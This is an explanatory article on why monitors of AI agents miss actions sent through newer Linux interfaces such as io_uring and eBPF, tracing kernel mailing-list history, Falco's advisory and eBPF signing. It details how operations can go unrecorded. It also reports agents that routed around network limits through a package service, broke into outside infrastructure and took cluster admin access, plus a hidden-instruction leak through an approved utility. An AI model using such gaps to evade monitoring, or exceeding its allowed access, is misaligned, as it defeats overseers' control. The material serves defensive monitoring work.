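# New system interfaces as blind spots for monitors of AI agents

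## What an agent monitor watches and why a new interface can escape it

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer or an online service through a harness, the software that runs the model, passes it information and carries out the actions it requests. People who deploy agents often add a monitor, which is software that records or judges what the agent does and can sometimes stop it. Each monitor observes only certain interfaces, the defined ways in which a program asks the operating system or a service to do something. Developers choose which interfaces a monitor observes at a particular time, and operating systems keep adding new ones afterward. A blind spot is a kind of action that the monitor does not record because it goes through an interface the developers did not include.

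Linux has well-documented cases of new interfaces escaping monitors, especially io_uring, which dates from 2019 and takes requests from queues in shared memory instead of through one system call each. The underlying reason is more general and can be seen even when an agent saves a file.

### From the model's request to the disk

To explain how agents work, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's message, the session history and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model has no access to the disk. It returns text that includes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool for writing files and supplies a path and some content. The harness parses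 the tool call, runs the tool, and adds the result to the messages that the model receives on its next turn.

The tool has no direct access to the disk either. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, processes and the network. A program ordinarily makes a separate system call to the kernel for each operation, such as opening a file, writing bytes to it or closing it. File requests go to the virtual file system, which *Overview of the Linux Virtual File System* (Gooch, 1999) describes as the layer that gives programs a single file interface while different file systems coexist underneath. The kernel turns the path into its internal object for the file, checks for errors and checks the user's ordinary permissions, then calls a hook just before it accesses the object.

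A hook is a point in running code where a monitor is notified of an event or can refuse it. The hooks here belong to Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework that Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, designed to let different security policies plug into one kernel. They rejected checking requests at the system call because a program can change its data between the check and the use, and because the system call may not offer enough context for a decision. If no module denies the request at the hook, the kernel changes the file and the new content reaches the disk.

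Every stage of this route can produce a record, but the records differ a good deal. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring which agent actions a control checks, compares what several positions reveal about access to the same file. The table extends this comparison to the whole route.

| Place on the route | What a record can hold | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool name, arguments, session and turn | Whatever the tool does beyond its stated arguments |
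| Gateway between harness and tool servers | Content and headers of each request that passes | Calls that take another path |
| System call | Type of call, its arguments, the calling process | Tool, session and purpose |
| LSM hook | The file object, the process, the kind of access | Tool, session and purpose; most attempts that ordinary permissions already refused |
| Disk | Changed content and time of change | The route by which the change came |

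Descriptions of monitors often mention two Linux mechanisms, seccomp and eBPF. Seccomp is a filter at the system call entrance that limits which calls a process may make. It can test a call's number and the values of its arguments, but it cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory, so for a request to open a file, it has the address where the file name is stored but not the name. eBPF is a way to load small programs into the running kernel, which checks them before they run. It has no fixed place on the system call route. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to attach probes both to system calls and to the encryption library through which an agent communicates with its model. The label "eBPF-based" therefore doesn't tell a buyer where a monitor's probes are, which is what the buyer most needs to know.

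Recording and blocking are separate abilities. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists the values a filter can return. One value logs the call and lets it run. Another refuses the call and returns an error to the program. A third lets the call run, and the kernel offers no way to log it. An interface can therefore be open and recorded, closed and unrecorded, or open and unrecorded. Only the last is a blind spot, because calls to a closed interface have no effect. LSM leans towards blocking because Wright and colleagues built it for access control, not auditing. When the ordinary permission check has already refused a request, the kernel generally does not call the module. Smalley, Fraser and Vance point out in *Linux Security Modules*, the kernel's documentation of the hooks, that the framework provides only the infrastructure and the modules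 have to provide the security.

### The blind spot as a difference between two sets

A monitor's blind spot is the set of operations that the platform lets an agent use to produce an effect but that the monitor does not watch. It grows whenever the platform adds such operations and the monitor does not start watching them.

Suppose a platform offers 40 ways to change a file, and a monitor watches 38 of them. The blind spot is the other two, and coverage, the share of possible actions that the monitor observes, is 95%. An upgrade then adds four new ways to change a file, which the monitor doesn't watch. The blind spot grows to six and coverage drops to 86%, although nobody altered the monitor. Every test its developers wrote for the original 38 still passes, so those tests don't reveal the drop.

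The blind spot depends on which members the two sets share, so comparing their totals is not enough to find it. Suppose the upgrade had instead retired four watched operations and added four new ones. P would still have 40 members and the monitor's list would still have 38 lines, but four of those lines would refer to operations that no longer exist, and the blind spot would again have six members.

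Coverage of possible actions can also differ widely from coverage of actual ones. If an agent changes 1,000 files in a day, ten of them through unwatched operations, the monitor's practical coverage is 99%. If a programming library that the agent's scripts use then switches to one of the new operations, and 400 changes that the monitor used to record now go through it, practical coverage falls to 59%. A single addition to P is enough to cause this drop, and the agent and its operator may not notice any change.

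Deciding what counts as one member of P takes some care. For legacy reasons, Linux has pairs of system calls that do almost the same thing. *ClawLess* (2026), which translates security policies for agents into rules on system calls, gives open and openat as an example. A monitor at the system call entrance needs both on its list, while a monitor at the LSM hook needs only one entry because both calls lead to the same file object. Conversely, one system call can be the entrance to many different operations. A list that counts such a call as a single watched item looks complete, but its owner may learn very little from it about what went through.

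Moving the monitor into the kernel reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Nearly everything passes through the kernel, but a monitor there observes only the places where someone attached a probe, so the set W is still a list of hooks. Zheng and colleagues argue that kernel-level monitoring leaves no system action unobserved, which is reasonable as a description of what can be seen from the kernel, but not of what an actual monitor sees. When Toyoda and colleagues ran a real kernel-level control, one outgoing network message escaped it because the control had no hook for that kind of send.

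### What a fixed list gives up

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user or program may do. The mechanism must be protected from tampering, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. An agent monitor that a new interface can bypass does not meet the second requirement.

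His example of a failure, which is still instructive, was the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. A routine request could therefore bypass the check, even though the check itself was sound. The operating system could also be considered the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

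*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew design principles from similar experience, and two of them bear directly on the set P − W. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults require explicit permission for access, so anything nobody thought about stays closed. The paper supports the second principle by observing that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block legitimate access, which somebody then complains about, while an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access that should be blocked, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

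A monitor with a fixed list can satisfy two of Anderson's requirements, because it can be hard to tamper with and a short list makes it easier to test. It loses complete mediation as soon as the platform adds an operation that is not on the list. It never had fail-safe defaults, because it ignores anything unlisted. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about mistakes is quite relevant here, since users won't report a missing log entry.

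A default-deny rule refuses every operation that nobody has explicitly allowed. If the platform permits only a set A, the blind spot becomes (P ∩ A) − W, the operations that exist and are allowed but that the monitor does not watch. A new interface enlarges P but not A, so the blind spot does not change. If the monitor watches everything in A, the blind spot is empty. In the earlier example, the four new operations would fail until somebody reviewed them.

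The allowed set A is hard to write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, applies complete mediation to agents and finds that security policies usually assume a well-defined set of possible actions. But agents combine tools as they run, visit arbitrary addresses and produce unbounded sequences of operations. An allowed set tight enough to help may also stop the agent from doing its work. This problem is smaller for system interfaces than for web addresses or tools, because the kernel's operations form a finite list that someone can go through.

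### Never seen, not understood, wrongly judged

When a monitor fails to catch a harmful action, people tend to say that it "missed" it, and the word covers three different failures.

An event may never reach the monitor. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a system for tracing which process touched which file, is motivated by such cases. A trace inside the agent's application may omit the work of generated scripts, native programs or child processes that nobody connected to the trace.

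A monitor can also record an event without enough context to interpret it. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, gives the example of two file writes that are identical at the system call, although one results from legitimate reasoning and the other from a malicious entry in the agent's memory. Zheng and colleagues call the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions the semantic gap. Much recent work on agent monitoring tries to close this gap by matching kernel events to the model output that led to them.

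In other cases the record and the context were both available, but the decision was still wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but let one common network utility run without approval. An attacker's hidden instructions used that exception to leak secrets. Because a check can apply a mistaken rule, Toyoda and colleagues call an action "checked" if it crossed a point of enforcement, whether or not the control decided correctly.

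Each kind of failure needs its own remedy. An organisation can rewrite a bad rule, and it can reread a confusing log once it has better information. But if the monitor never recorded the event, there is no log to reread, and using a more capable model as the judge does not help because it can judge only the records it receives. New interfaces cause this last kind of failure, so buying better analysis does not fix it.

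An action that escapes one monitor may still be visible to another. The script that left no trace in the application may have left a full one in the kernel. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the general rule that the boundary at which a system enforces its policy determines both which operations are visible and which effects it can block.

### When the watched program is an agent

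Monitors of conventional programs have blind spots too, but a conventional program's code is fixed before it runs. An administrator can find out which interfaces a database server uses, watch those, and expect the list to hold until the next release. Agents have no such fixed list. According to *AgentLoupe* (2026), a kernel-level tool for observing agents, the same request leads to a different and unpredictable set of system actions on each run. Pirch and colleagues find the same variability in the written skills that extend many agents. A skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model picks the tools at the time, depending on the context, the task and the model itself.

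A filter that relies on a guess about the agent's method can fail when the agent uses a different one. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that monitors only commands of the version-control program git, which fails if the agent gets a similar result with a download tool and a shell. The agent need not intend to evade the monitor. If it writes a short program to save the forecast faster, the program may call a library that uses a newer kernel interface, and that interface may not appear in either the tool call or the agent's account of its work. A rarely used interface might reasonably arouse suspicion when a human intruder uses it, but it is weak evidence that an agent is concealing something. An agent's good behaviour is equally weak protection against the gap, because a well-behaved agent can also use an interface that the monitor doesn't watch.

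*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluation with some of the models' safeguards disabled. The agents' direct network connections were restricted, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. The agents used it to get around the restrictions and to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. During their evaluation tasks, they compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them. The agents crossed boundaries, so this was not innocent use, and the failure was in a restriction rather than a log. The incident still has the structure of P − W, because the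 defenders had covered the direct connections but not the route through the package service, which the agents found while pursuing their assigned tasks.

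## Why monitors missed io_uring and how the gap was narrowed

Linux 5.1, released in May 2019, added io_uring, a second way for programs to request work from the kernel. The kernel's audit system had no record type for the individual requests until January 2022, and some security products still missed them in 2025. Kernel developers argue on public mailing lists, and their discussions give an unusually good account of who noticed the gap, what closing it involved and how a smaller one opened in 2022.

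### Two queues in shared memory

Jens Axboe, then an engineer at Facebook, wrote io_uring because he thought aio, the existing interface for asynchronous input and output, was slow and limited. Asynchronous means that a program can do other work while it waits for a request to finish. Databases and web servers depend on this because they may have thousands of reads and writes under way at once. In a conference talk, *Faster IO through io_uring* (Axboe, 2019), he complained that aio was of little use for ordinary buffered files, was not always asynchronous even for the special files it did suit, and had too much overhead from system calls and copying. In *What's new with io_uring* (Axboe, 2022), he still called aio "pretty horrible and inefficient".

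A system call takes time because the processor has to switch from the program to the kernel and back. This delay is negligible for a single call but becomes significant at a few million calls a second. io_uring avoids most of these switches with two queues in memory that the program and the kernel share.

The *io_uring(7)* page of the Linux Programmer's Manual describes the procedure. The program adds an entry to the tail of the submission queue describing the operation it wants, such as writing bytes to a file. It can add many entries before making a single system call to tell the kernel that work is waiting. The kernel takes entries from the head of the queue, carries them out in any order, and puts the results in the completion queue for the program to read. Each entry does the job of one system call, and its result contains what that call would have returned. A program can also have the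 kernel start a thread that keeps checking the submission queue, so the program doesn't need to announce new entries.

Axboe reported that an internal cache at Facebook went from 1.7 million to 2.3 million queries per second with io_uring, about 35% more. His list of adopters already included the Postgres database and libuv, the input/output library for Node.js. An agent that writes a short script could therefore end up using io_uring through somebody else's code.

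Axboe's slides quote a complaint from Linus Torvalds, who decides what enters Linux, that io_uring was probably another failed interface, one that "we will have absolutely zero visibility into". He probably meant bugs that developers would never hear about, since the rest of the quoted message is about bugs. But the phrase also turned out to be true of many security monitors. Linux added io_uring on March 8, 2019, two months after Axboe first posted it.

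### What a monitor at the system call records

Suppose an agent's script makes 100 writes to files that are already open. If it uses ordinary system calls, a monitor hooked to the write call records 100 events. If it submits the writes through io_uring instead, the monitor records none of them, because the script never makes the write call.

A monitor that also watches io_uring's own system calls records three events, one when the script sets up the queues and one for each of the two batches. The arguments of the batch call include the number of entries, so the monitor's owner can see that the script submitted two batches of 50 requests. The details of the requests are in shared memory, which a hook that looks only at the system call and its arguments doesn't read. Seccomp has the same limitation. If a kernel thread checks the queue, the two batch events may disappear too, leaving only the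 setup event.

io_uring has three system calls in all, for setting up the queues, submitting work and registering resources such as files. The number of operations behind them has grown a great deal. Axboe's 2019 slides list 12, one of which does nothing. By 2025 there were 61, according to InfoQ's *Linux Security Tools Bypassed by io_uring Rootkit Technique, ARMO Research Reveals*. A monitor that listed all three system calls in 2019 would have had an equally complete list of them in 2025, while the number of operations it couldn't tell apart had increased fivefold.

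LSM hooks were much less affected. Once the kernel takes an entry from the queue, it generally runs the same internal code as the equivalent system call, and that code contains the hooks. Another developer had checked this in the thread that Schaufler (2021) replied to in *audit,io_uring,io-wq*. The developer found that io_uring's main network operations passed the same LSM hooks as the corresponding system calls, and that opening a file through io_uring went through the same function as opening it normally. He asked why io_uring needed anything special.

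Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16* quotes the eventual pull request, the message asking Torvalds to accept the changes, as naming two missing things. The first was an audit context, the structure in which the kernel collects the details of an event for its log. The kernel had built this around system calls, and io_uring requests are not system calls. The second was a set of LSM hooks for io_uring's more unusual features, such as running a request under credentials other than the process's current ones. The pull request did not name the ordinary operations as a gap in access control.

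### The cost of auditing every request

Paul Moore, who maintains the kernel's audit system and the security module SELinux, posted the first draft of these changes on May 21, 2021. By coincidence, another developer had posted an overlapping set of patches a few days earlier. In his covering message, *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring*, Moore (2021) called his patches "still rather crude" and asked for tests.

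The draft called the audit code before and after every request. To measure the effect on speed, Axboe (2021), in *audit,io_uring,io-wq*, ran random reads on a single processor core and averaged four runs. The core completed 3.03 million reads per second without the patches and 2.89 million with them, a drop of 4.5%. When a kernel thread submitted the reads, the drop was 4.8%. No audit rules were in force during the test, so the patches would have slowed reads even for people who had never asked for a log. In a follow-up, Axboe (2021) switched auditing off and found that empty requests ran about 1.5% slower than before the patches, while the read test did not improve. He said he meant the numbers as measurements, not as an argument for or against auditing.

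He did, however, propose auditing only the operations that people care about, such as opening, creating and deleting files. The audit system had ignored plain reads and writes through aio for about two decades, apparently without complaint. Moore was doubtful because he thought that most of io_uring's operations were relevant to security, and that choosing among them would make new operations more likely to go unaudited.

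Steve Grubb, who works on auditing at Red Hat, agreed with parts of both positions. Grubb (2021), in *audit, io_uring, io-wq*, wrote that security requirements generally cover access to resources, such as opening a file or making a connection, and that logging every read and write would overwhelm whoever had to analyze the log. He guessed that a quarter to a third of the operations were interesting. But he conceded Moore's point about new operations, and added that organisations that use auditing are often legally required to do so. For example, if a computer holds a new medical discovery, its owners need to know who looked at the documents, however much this slows the machine.

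Leaving individual reads out of the log is reasonable if the log already records the opening of the file, because a program normally has to open a file before it can read it. The log then shows who had access, which was Grubb's question. It doesn't show how much of the file an agent read or how often the agent wrote to it, so a monitor that needs those figures must get them elsewhere.

The September 2021 version adopted selective auditing. In *audit, io_uring, io-wq*, Moore (2021) gave each operation an optional flag that exempts it from auditing, and the kernel audits any operation without the flag. This default addresses much of Moore's earlier worry, because a developer who adds an operation and forgets about auditing will produce unwanted records, which somebody may complain about, instead of a silent gap. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended fail-safe defaults for access control for the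 same reason. A developer could still set the flag on an operation that deserves a record, and Moore asks for great care about this in his description. He had also rearranged the quick checks that come first when auditing is inactive, so Axboe's figure of nearly 5% applies to the draft and may not apply to the released code.

Linux 5.16, released in January 2022, included the changes, but two details limit how much they help in practice. The kernel writes io_uring requests as a new type of audit record with its own filtering, so administrators cannot assume that existing rules for system calls cover them. trackr.live's *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls* describes this problem for administrators of auditd, the usual program for collecting audit records. The changes also came one release too late for Linux 5.15, a long-term support version that many servers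 ran for years afterward. A fully patched machine can therefore still lack the audit records unless its distributor added them separately.

Schaufler, who maintains the Smack security module, thought much of this trouble was avoidable. He wrote that if io_uring's design had taken auditing and LSM into account, the developers could have dealt with performance at the start, but instead "it all has to be retrofit."

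### How a device feature shipped without a hook

The same thing happened again within months, on a smaller scale. Linux 5.19, released on July 31, 2022, let programs send device-specific commands through io_uring, for instance to a storage drive. These commands reached the device's driver through a new route inside the kernel. No existing LSM hook covered that route, and nobody had added one.

Luis Chamberlain, a kernel developer, proposed a hook in July 2022, and the discussion turned to why it had been missing. Axboe agreed that the hook should have been in the original patches. Schaufler (2022) quotes his explanation in *lsm,io_uring*. Axboe said he had written the basic framework, but a colleague had finished and posted it. Developers had discussed the feature at a conference that year, and as far as he knew, nobody had mentioned LSM. He didn't think about LSM much because "nobody I know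 uses it". He admitted that this would lead to oversights and asked the others not to assume ill intent.

Schaufler didn't assume any, and he agreed that io_uring addressed an important problem. But he said that well over six billion systems used LSM, including every Android device, and that the only ones without it were those that Linux developers had configured by hand for themselves. He gave no source for the total, but Android's use of LSM is enough to show that Axboe's acquaintances were an unusual sample.

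Chamberlain (2022) remembered the conference differently. He wrote in *lsm,io_uring* that he had told the colleague finishing the feature there that the hook was a priority, and had cringed when it was put off until "eventually". Both accounts could be true, since he may have said this in private. He wanted developers to discuss LSM requirements at general kernel meetings and inside companies, because security conferences mostly reach people who already agree.

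In reply, Axboe (2022) said in *lsm,io_uring* that he saw little to work out beyond one group of developers knowing what another needs. He also described device commands as something of an exception, because io_uring rarely lets programs do things they can't already do through system calls.

Axboe was right about the exception, which fits Moore's 2021 finding that operations with an older equivalent inherit its hooks while new abilities have none. But awareness may not be enough. Linux 5.19 shipped with the gap even though Chamberlain had pointed out the missing hook and everyone in the mailing-list argument knew about it 16 days before the release.

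Schaufler (2022), in *lsm,io_uring*, also objected to the proposed hook itself because it passed the complexity of device commands on to every security module. A module would have to understand each driver's own commands to judge them. On the Linux news site LWN, khuey (2022), in *Security requirements for new kernel features*, asked how this differed from ioctl, a much older system call for device commands with the same difficulty. Schaufler answered that security modules did cope with ioctl, though not satisfactorily, and that the kernel community had therefore already had a chance to learn from it.

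Linux adopted the hook anyway, though the first check built on it was coarse. In the patches Moore (2022) posted on August 22, *LSM hooks for IORING_OP_URING_CMD*, SELinux checks whether a program may send io_uring commands to a particular device or file, but doesn't check the individual command. Chamberlain wrote that the hook lets security modules inspect the details of a command, and that they can now "at least reject" the operation. Axboe expected that finer control might follow as developers extended the feature. In mid-September, Kroah-Hartman (2022), in *selinux*, proposed the SELinux part for an update to Linux 5.19, and Linux 6.0 included the hook in October 2022.

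A hook has no effect until a security module uses it. Moore wrote in May 2021 that a colleague was working on a patch for AppArmor, Ubuntu's default security module. AppArmor's support arrived in Linux 6.7 in January 2024. Phoronix's *AppArmor Adds IO_uring Mediation & Some Performance Optimizations* reported that this support initially covered only two io_uring features: the kernel thread that checks the queue and the use of other credentials. Each delay in the table is the time between public releases of Linux.

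| Missing protection | Feature released | Protection released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records for io_uring requests | 5.1, May 2019 | 5.16, January 2022 | 32 months |
| LSM hook for the queue-checking thread | 5.1, May 2019 | 5.16, January 2022 | 32 months |
| AppArmor's control of that thread | 5.1, May 2019 | 6.7, January 2024 | 56 months |
| LSM hook for device commands | 5.19, July 2022 | 6.0, October 2022 | 2 months |

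The table has no LSM row for ordinary file and network operations because the developers found nothing missing there. The hook placement that Wright and colleagues chose in 2002 still worked for io_uring, introduced in 2019, because programs had to pass the kernel's access check whichever queue or call they used. A hook placed where requests arrive misses requests that arrive somewhere else. But LSM hooks have this advantage only if kernel developers call them on every route to the object, and they had not done so on the route for device commands.

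### Security products and Falco's response

Most commercial and open-source monitors are not LSM modules, and many relied on system calls. According to InfoQ, this is partly because the kernel's checks restrict what an eBPF program can do, which pushes vendors towards the simplest design. Hooking system calls is simple and gives useful results quickly. Researchers had pointed to the problem with io_uring well before 2025. For example, *RingGuard* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed guarding io_uring itself with eBPF programs and measured an overhead of 7.8% for file operations.

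In April 2025 the security company ARMO showed that several Linux security products missed activity sent through io_uring. The security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *New Linux Rootkit* (2025) that the announcement was self-serving, because ARMO sells a product that it claims blocks this kind of attack. That is a good reason to be careful with ARMO's account of how serious the problem is and which product solves it, but the developers of one affected monitor confirmed the basic finding. A reader who commented under Schneier's post was surprised only that it had taken so long, and quoted an LWN article from four years earlier saying that nobody has a checklist for new kernel subsystems before they are added.

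The monitor was Falco, an open-source program that compares system calls with a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. Falco's security advisory explains the gap in the same terms as the kernel's documentation. Falco recorded the system calls that set up and operate the queues, but the operations inside the queues produced no separate system calls and therefore no events. According to the advisory, users are affected if they run Linux 5.1 or later and nothing prevents the use of io_uring. ARMO's announcement came 71 months after the release of 5.1, longer than any delay in the table.

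Falco's main remedy is a plugin called krsi, named after Kernel Runtime Security Instrumentation, a way of attaching eBPF programs to LSM hooks. The plugin collects events from system calls, io_uring and those hooks, so Falco can apply rules to operations that don't make their own system calls. It requires Falco 0.40 or later, and users have to enable it. Those who don't want the plugin can disable io_uring or write rules that raise an alert when a program sets up the queues in suspicious circumstances. Such rules may work well on a server where nothing normally uses io_uring, but they are less useful where a database or common library uses it constantly, because the setup looks the same whatever the program later requests.

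The advisory also notes that an intruder must get into a system before using io_uring to avoid detection, and that Falco still detects the intrusion. This is reassuring for conventional attacks, where io_uring removes only some of the defender's chances to notice something, but much less so for agents. An agent's operator has deliberately let it in and given it permission to run code, so there is no intrusion to detect, and the agent's first unwanted action may be one that generates no event. This difference became more relevant to Falco in May 2026, when Falco (2026) announced Prempti, an extension for AI coding agents.

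### Support in late 2026

An operator with a current kernel can now close most of the original gap, but has to combine several tools to do it. The audit system can log the io_uring operations that its developers have not exempted, if the administrator's rules include them. SELinux, Smack and AppArmor all have some control over io_uring's special features. Falco's plugin covers io_uring if the operator turns it on. A vendor's claim to "support io_uring" may therefore mean any of three very different levels of protection: the monitor records the setup of the queues, records the operations inside them, or can refuse some of those operations.

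Seccomp still can't examine the requests in the queue. *Task-level io_uring restrictions*, an LWN article, calls io_uring "for all practical purposes, an independent system-call API" and says that applications relying on seccomp have had to disable io_uring outright. Axboe has since added a separate mechanism. The kernel developer Thorsten Leemhuis reported that Linux 7.0, released in 2026, accepts filters for io_uring operations, and that a process can inherit these restrictions. A harness could in principle use them to let an agent's programs read and write files through io_uring while refusing everything else. Existing seccomp policies don't gain this ability automatically, and a monitor would still need a log of the operations that the filters allow.

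Landlock, a security module that lets a program restrict itself, had no io_uring hooks of its own as of June 2026. The module's maintainer, Mickaël Salaün, rejected earlier reports that io_uring's stored credentials let programs bypass its restrictions, in an exchange with Axboe (2026), in *Landlock*. He explained that when a restricted process stores its credentials in an io_uring instance, it stores the restrictions with them, so they also apply to whoever uses those credentials later. He planned to clarify the documentation on this point, and the project still had an open request to add tests for io_uring.

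## Watching eBPF programs and code that runs without a file

io_uring gives programs a different way to request ordinary operations. eBPF and fileless execution, two other Linux features, cause different problems for monitors. eBPF lets a privileged process add code to the running kernel, and a monitor may record that this code was loaded but not what it does afterwards. Fileless execution means running code from memory, so a monitor may record that something ran but have no file to identify it by. Networking tools, container software and programming languages use these features for ordinary work, so an operator can't treat every use as an attack.

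### How an eBPF program enters the kernel

Suppose a company wants a log entry whenever an agent's process opens a file. Its developers write a short program and compile it into bytecode, instructions that the kernel can translate for any processor. A privileged process then passes the bytecode to the kernel with the bpf() system call.

A kernel component called the verifier first analyzes the program. According to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), the verifier rejects programs that use uninitialized registers, access memory outside their bounds, might loop forever or are too complex. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates an accepted program into machine code. The privileged process then attaches the program to a hook, and the kernel runs it whenever the corresponding event occurs.

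The type of hook determines whether an eBPF program can block an operation. A program on an LSM hook can refuse the operation, while one on a tracepoint, a fixed marker in the kernel's code, runs after the event and can only record it. Programs can keep data between runs in maps, which are tables in kernel memory, and programs on different hooks can share a map. For example, one program could record that a process has read a password file, and another could check for that record before letting the process open a network connection.

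Once attached, an eBPF program runs without making system calls. A monitor at the system call entrance therefore records the loading but none of the later runs, much as it records the setup of io_uring's queues but not the requests in them. LSM hooks help less with eBPF than with io_uring, because they check what ordinary programs ask the kernel to do, and an eBPF program is already inside the kernel. The best time to record or refuse the program is when it loads.

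### The same mechanism for monitors and intruders

An eBPF program can observe every process on a machine without changes to the kernel's source code, which is why so many monitors use eBPF. An intruder with administrator's rights can get the same view. Huang, Sampson and colleagues report in *SoK*, a 2025 survey of eBPF's memory safety, that attackers have used eBPF. The survey examined malicious eBPF programs as well as public ones. The eBPF verifier doesn't prevent this misuse, because it checks whether a program could damage kernel memory, not what the program is for.

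Even this narrower check is hard to get right. The kernel makes no further checks of a program's memory safety after the verifier accepts it. The verifier had more than 22,000 lines of code in Linux 6.11, 11 times as many as in its first version. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to test completely, and the verifier has been moving away from that for a decade. But Huang and colleagues also found that ordinary eBPF programs are mostly safe. They could not fully prove the safety of between 37 and 85 of the memory operations in public programs, or 1.6% to 3.7%. The greater danger probably comes from programs written to exploit a flaw, so it is important to control who can load eBPF programs.

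### What the record of eBPF's faults shows

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,388 records from 2016 to 2025 from fixes to the kernel's source code, public vulnerability databases and syzbot, a system that continuously tests the kernel. Removing irrelevant records and merging duplicates left 2,766 vulnerabilities. About 67% were in the runtime, the part of eBPF that runs accepted programs and connects them to maps and other kernel functions. Another 19% were in the verifier, 8% in the JIT compiler and 6% in the supporting tools outside the kernel.

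The researchers then examined a sample of 642 by hand to find the causes. Most, 420, were again in the runtime. The most common cause, with 135 cases, was concurrency errors, in which two pieces of code used the same data at the same time without proper coordination. Another 100 were flaws elsewhere in the kernel that eBPF had made reachable, and 80 were mistakes in tracking whether a kernel object was still in use. These three causes account for 49% of the sample.

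Huang and colleagues, by contrast, call the verifier the most vulnerable part of eBPF. They counted entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, which supplied only 7% of the cases in the 2026 study, while kernel fixes supplied 88%. Neither count is clearly better. The catalogue leaves out many security problems because developers often fix them without announcing them, while a kernel fix may repair a fault that no attacker could have used. The figure of 2,766 is therefore not a count of usable security holes. A check of 600 randomly chosen records found 96.7% of them correctly included, so the data seem fairly clean.

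One of the study's cases closely resembles a monitor's blind spot. The verifier had a list of pointer types that programs could not do arithmetic on until they had confirmed that the pointer was valid. Linux 5.8 introduced a type that belonged on the list, but nobody added it, so the verifier allowed arithmetic on it before that confirmation. Chen and colleagues conclude that later checks could not reliably have made up for this, and that the verifier's own rules had to be corrected.

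In the same study, syzkaller, the testing program behind syzbot, ran on Linux 5.10 for 72 hours. It executed about 140 million test programs, but only 4,165 of them reached anything new, mostly in the first ten hours. It reached code in the runtime, the verifier and the JIT compiler, but the faults it found came from a small part of the runtime. The experiment covered only one kernel version, but it suggests that coverage figures can mislead, because a test can run code many times without creating the conditions in which that code fails.

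### Who may load a program

Most of these faults are easier to exploit with the ability to load eBPF programs, so the first control is to limit that ability. Linux divides an administrator's powers into separate capabilities. eBPF Docs' *BPF Token* explains that loading originally required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which also grants many powers unrelated to eBPF. Linux 5.8 introduced the narrower CAP_BPF. Network programs also need CAP_NET_ADMIN, and tracing programs, which many monitors use, also need CAP_PERFMON. A monitor can therefore load its programs without full administrator's rights. An agent rarely needs to load any, and an operator who wants to prevent it from doing so should withhold both CAP_BPF and CAP_SYS_ADMIN, since CAP_SYS_ADMIN still allows loading.

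Linux 6.9 added tokens as another way to grant permission to use eBPF. A privileged process, such as the software that starts containers, can issue a token that lets a process inside a container use certain eBPF commands, map types and program types. Previously, a process that held the capabilities only within its own user namespace, which limits where they apply, could not load tracing programs, because these programs can observe sensitive activity throughout the kernel. An inventory that lists only capabilities will miss an agent's container that has a token.

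Linux also used to let ordinary users load some kinds of eBPF program. Gupta (2021), in *bpf*, turned this off by default in Linux 5.16, mainly because such programs could help users exploit speculative execution flaws, which leak data from the processor. Many distributions had already done the same. The setting, kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled, has three values (*Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/*, Linux kernel documentation). With 0, ordinary users can load programs. With 2, the usual default, they can't, but an administrator can lift the ban at any time. With 1, they can't, and nobody can lift the ban while the kernel is running. A machine that runs agents should normally use 1. None of the values affects processes that hold the capabilities, so limits on capabilities are still necessary.

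### Signatures and records of each load

Linux 6.18 added signatures for eBPF programs, as Alden (2025) reports in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*. A publisher signs the program, and the kernel checks the signature against trusted keys when it loads the program. Singh (2025), who wrote the change, explains that the kernel refuses programs with invalid signatures but still loads unsigned ones so that existing software keeps working. Security modules can refuse unsigned programs. Without such a rule, signatures identify the programs a known publisher has approved but don't stop others from loading.

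Kernel developers disagreed about what information a security module should have when it makes this decision, an argument similar to the one over io_uring's device commands. Some signed programs are small loaders that set up the real program from accompanying data. If a loader checks its own data after it starts, the security module has to decide before that check. Borkmann (2026), in *Documentation/bpf*, describes a design in which the kernel checks both the loader and its data before calling the LSM hook, so the module receives a result of either verified or unsigned. According to *BPF signing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel checks the same data objects that the program will use, so nobody can substitute others after the check. Boscaccy (2026), in *security*, proposed a separate module called Hornet that would check signatures more strictly and leave the policy decision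 to other modules.

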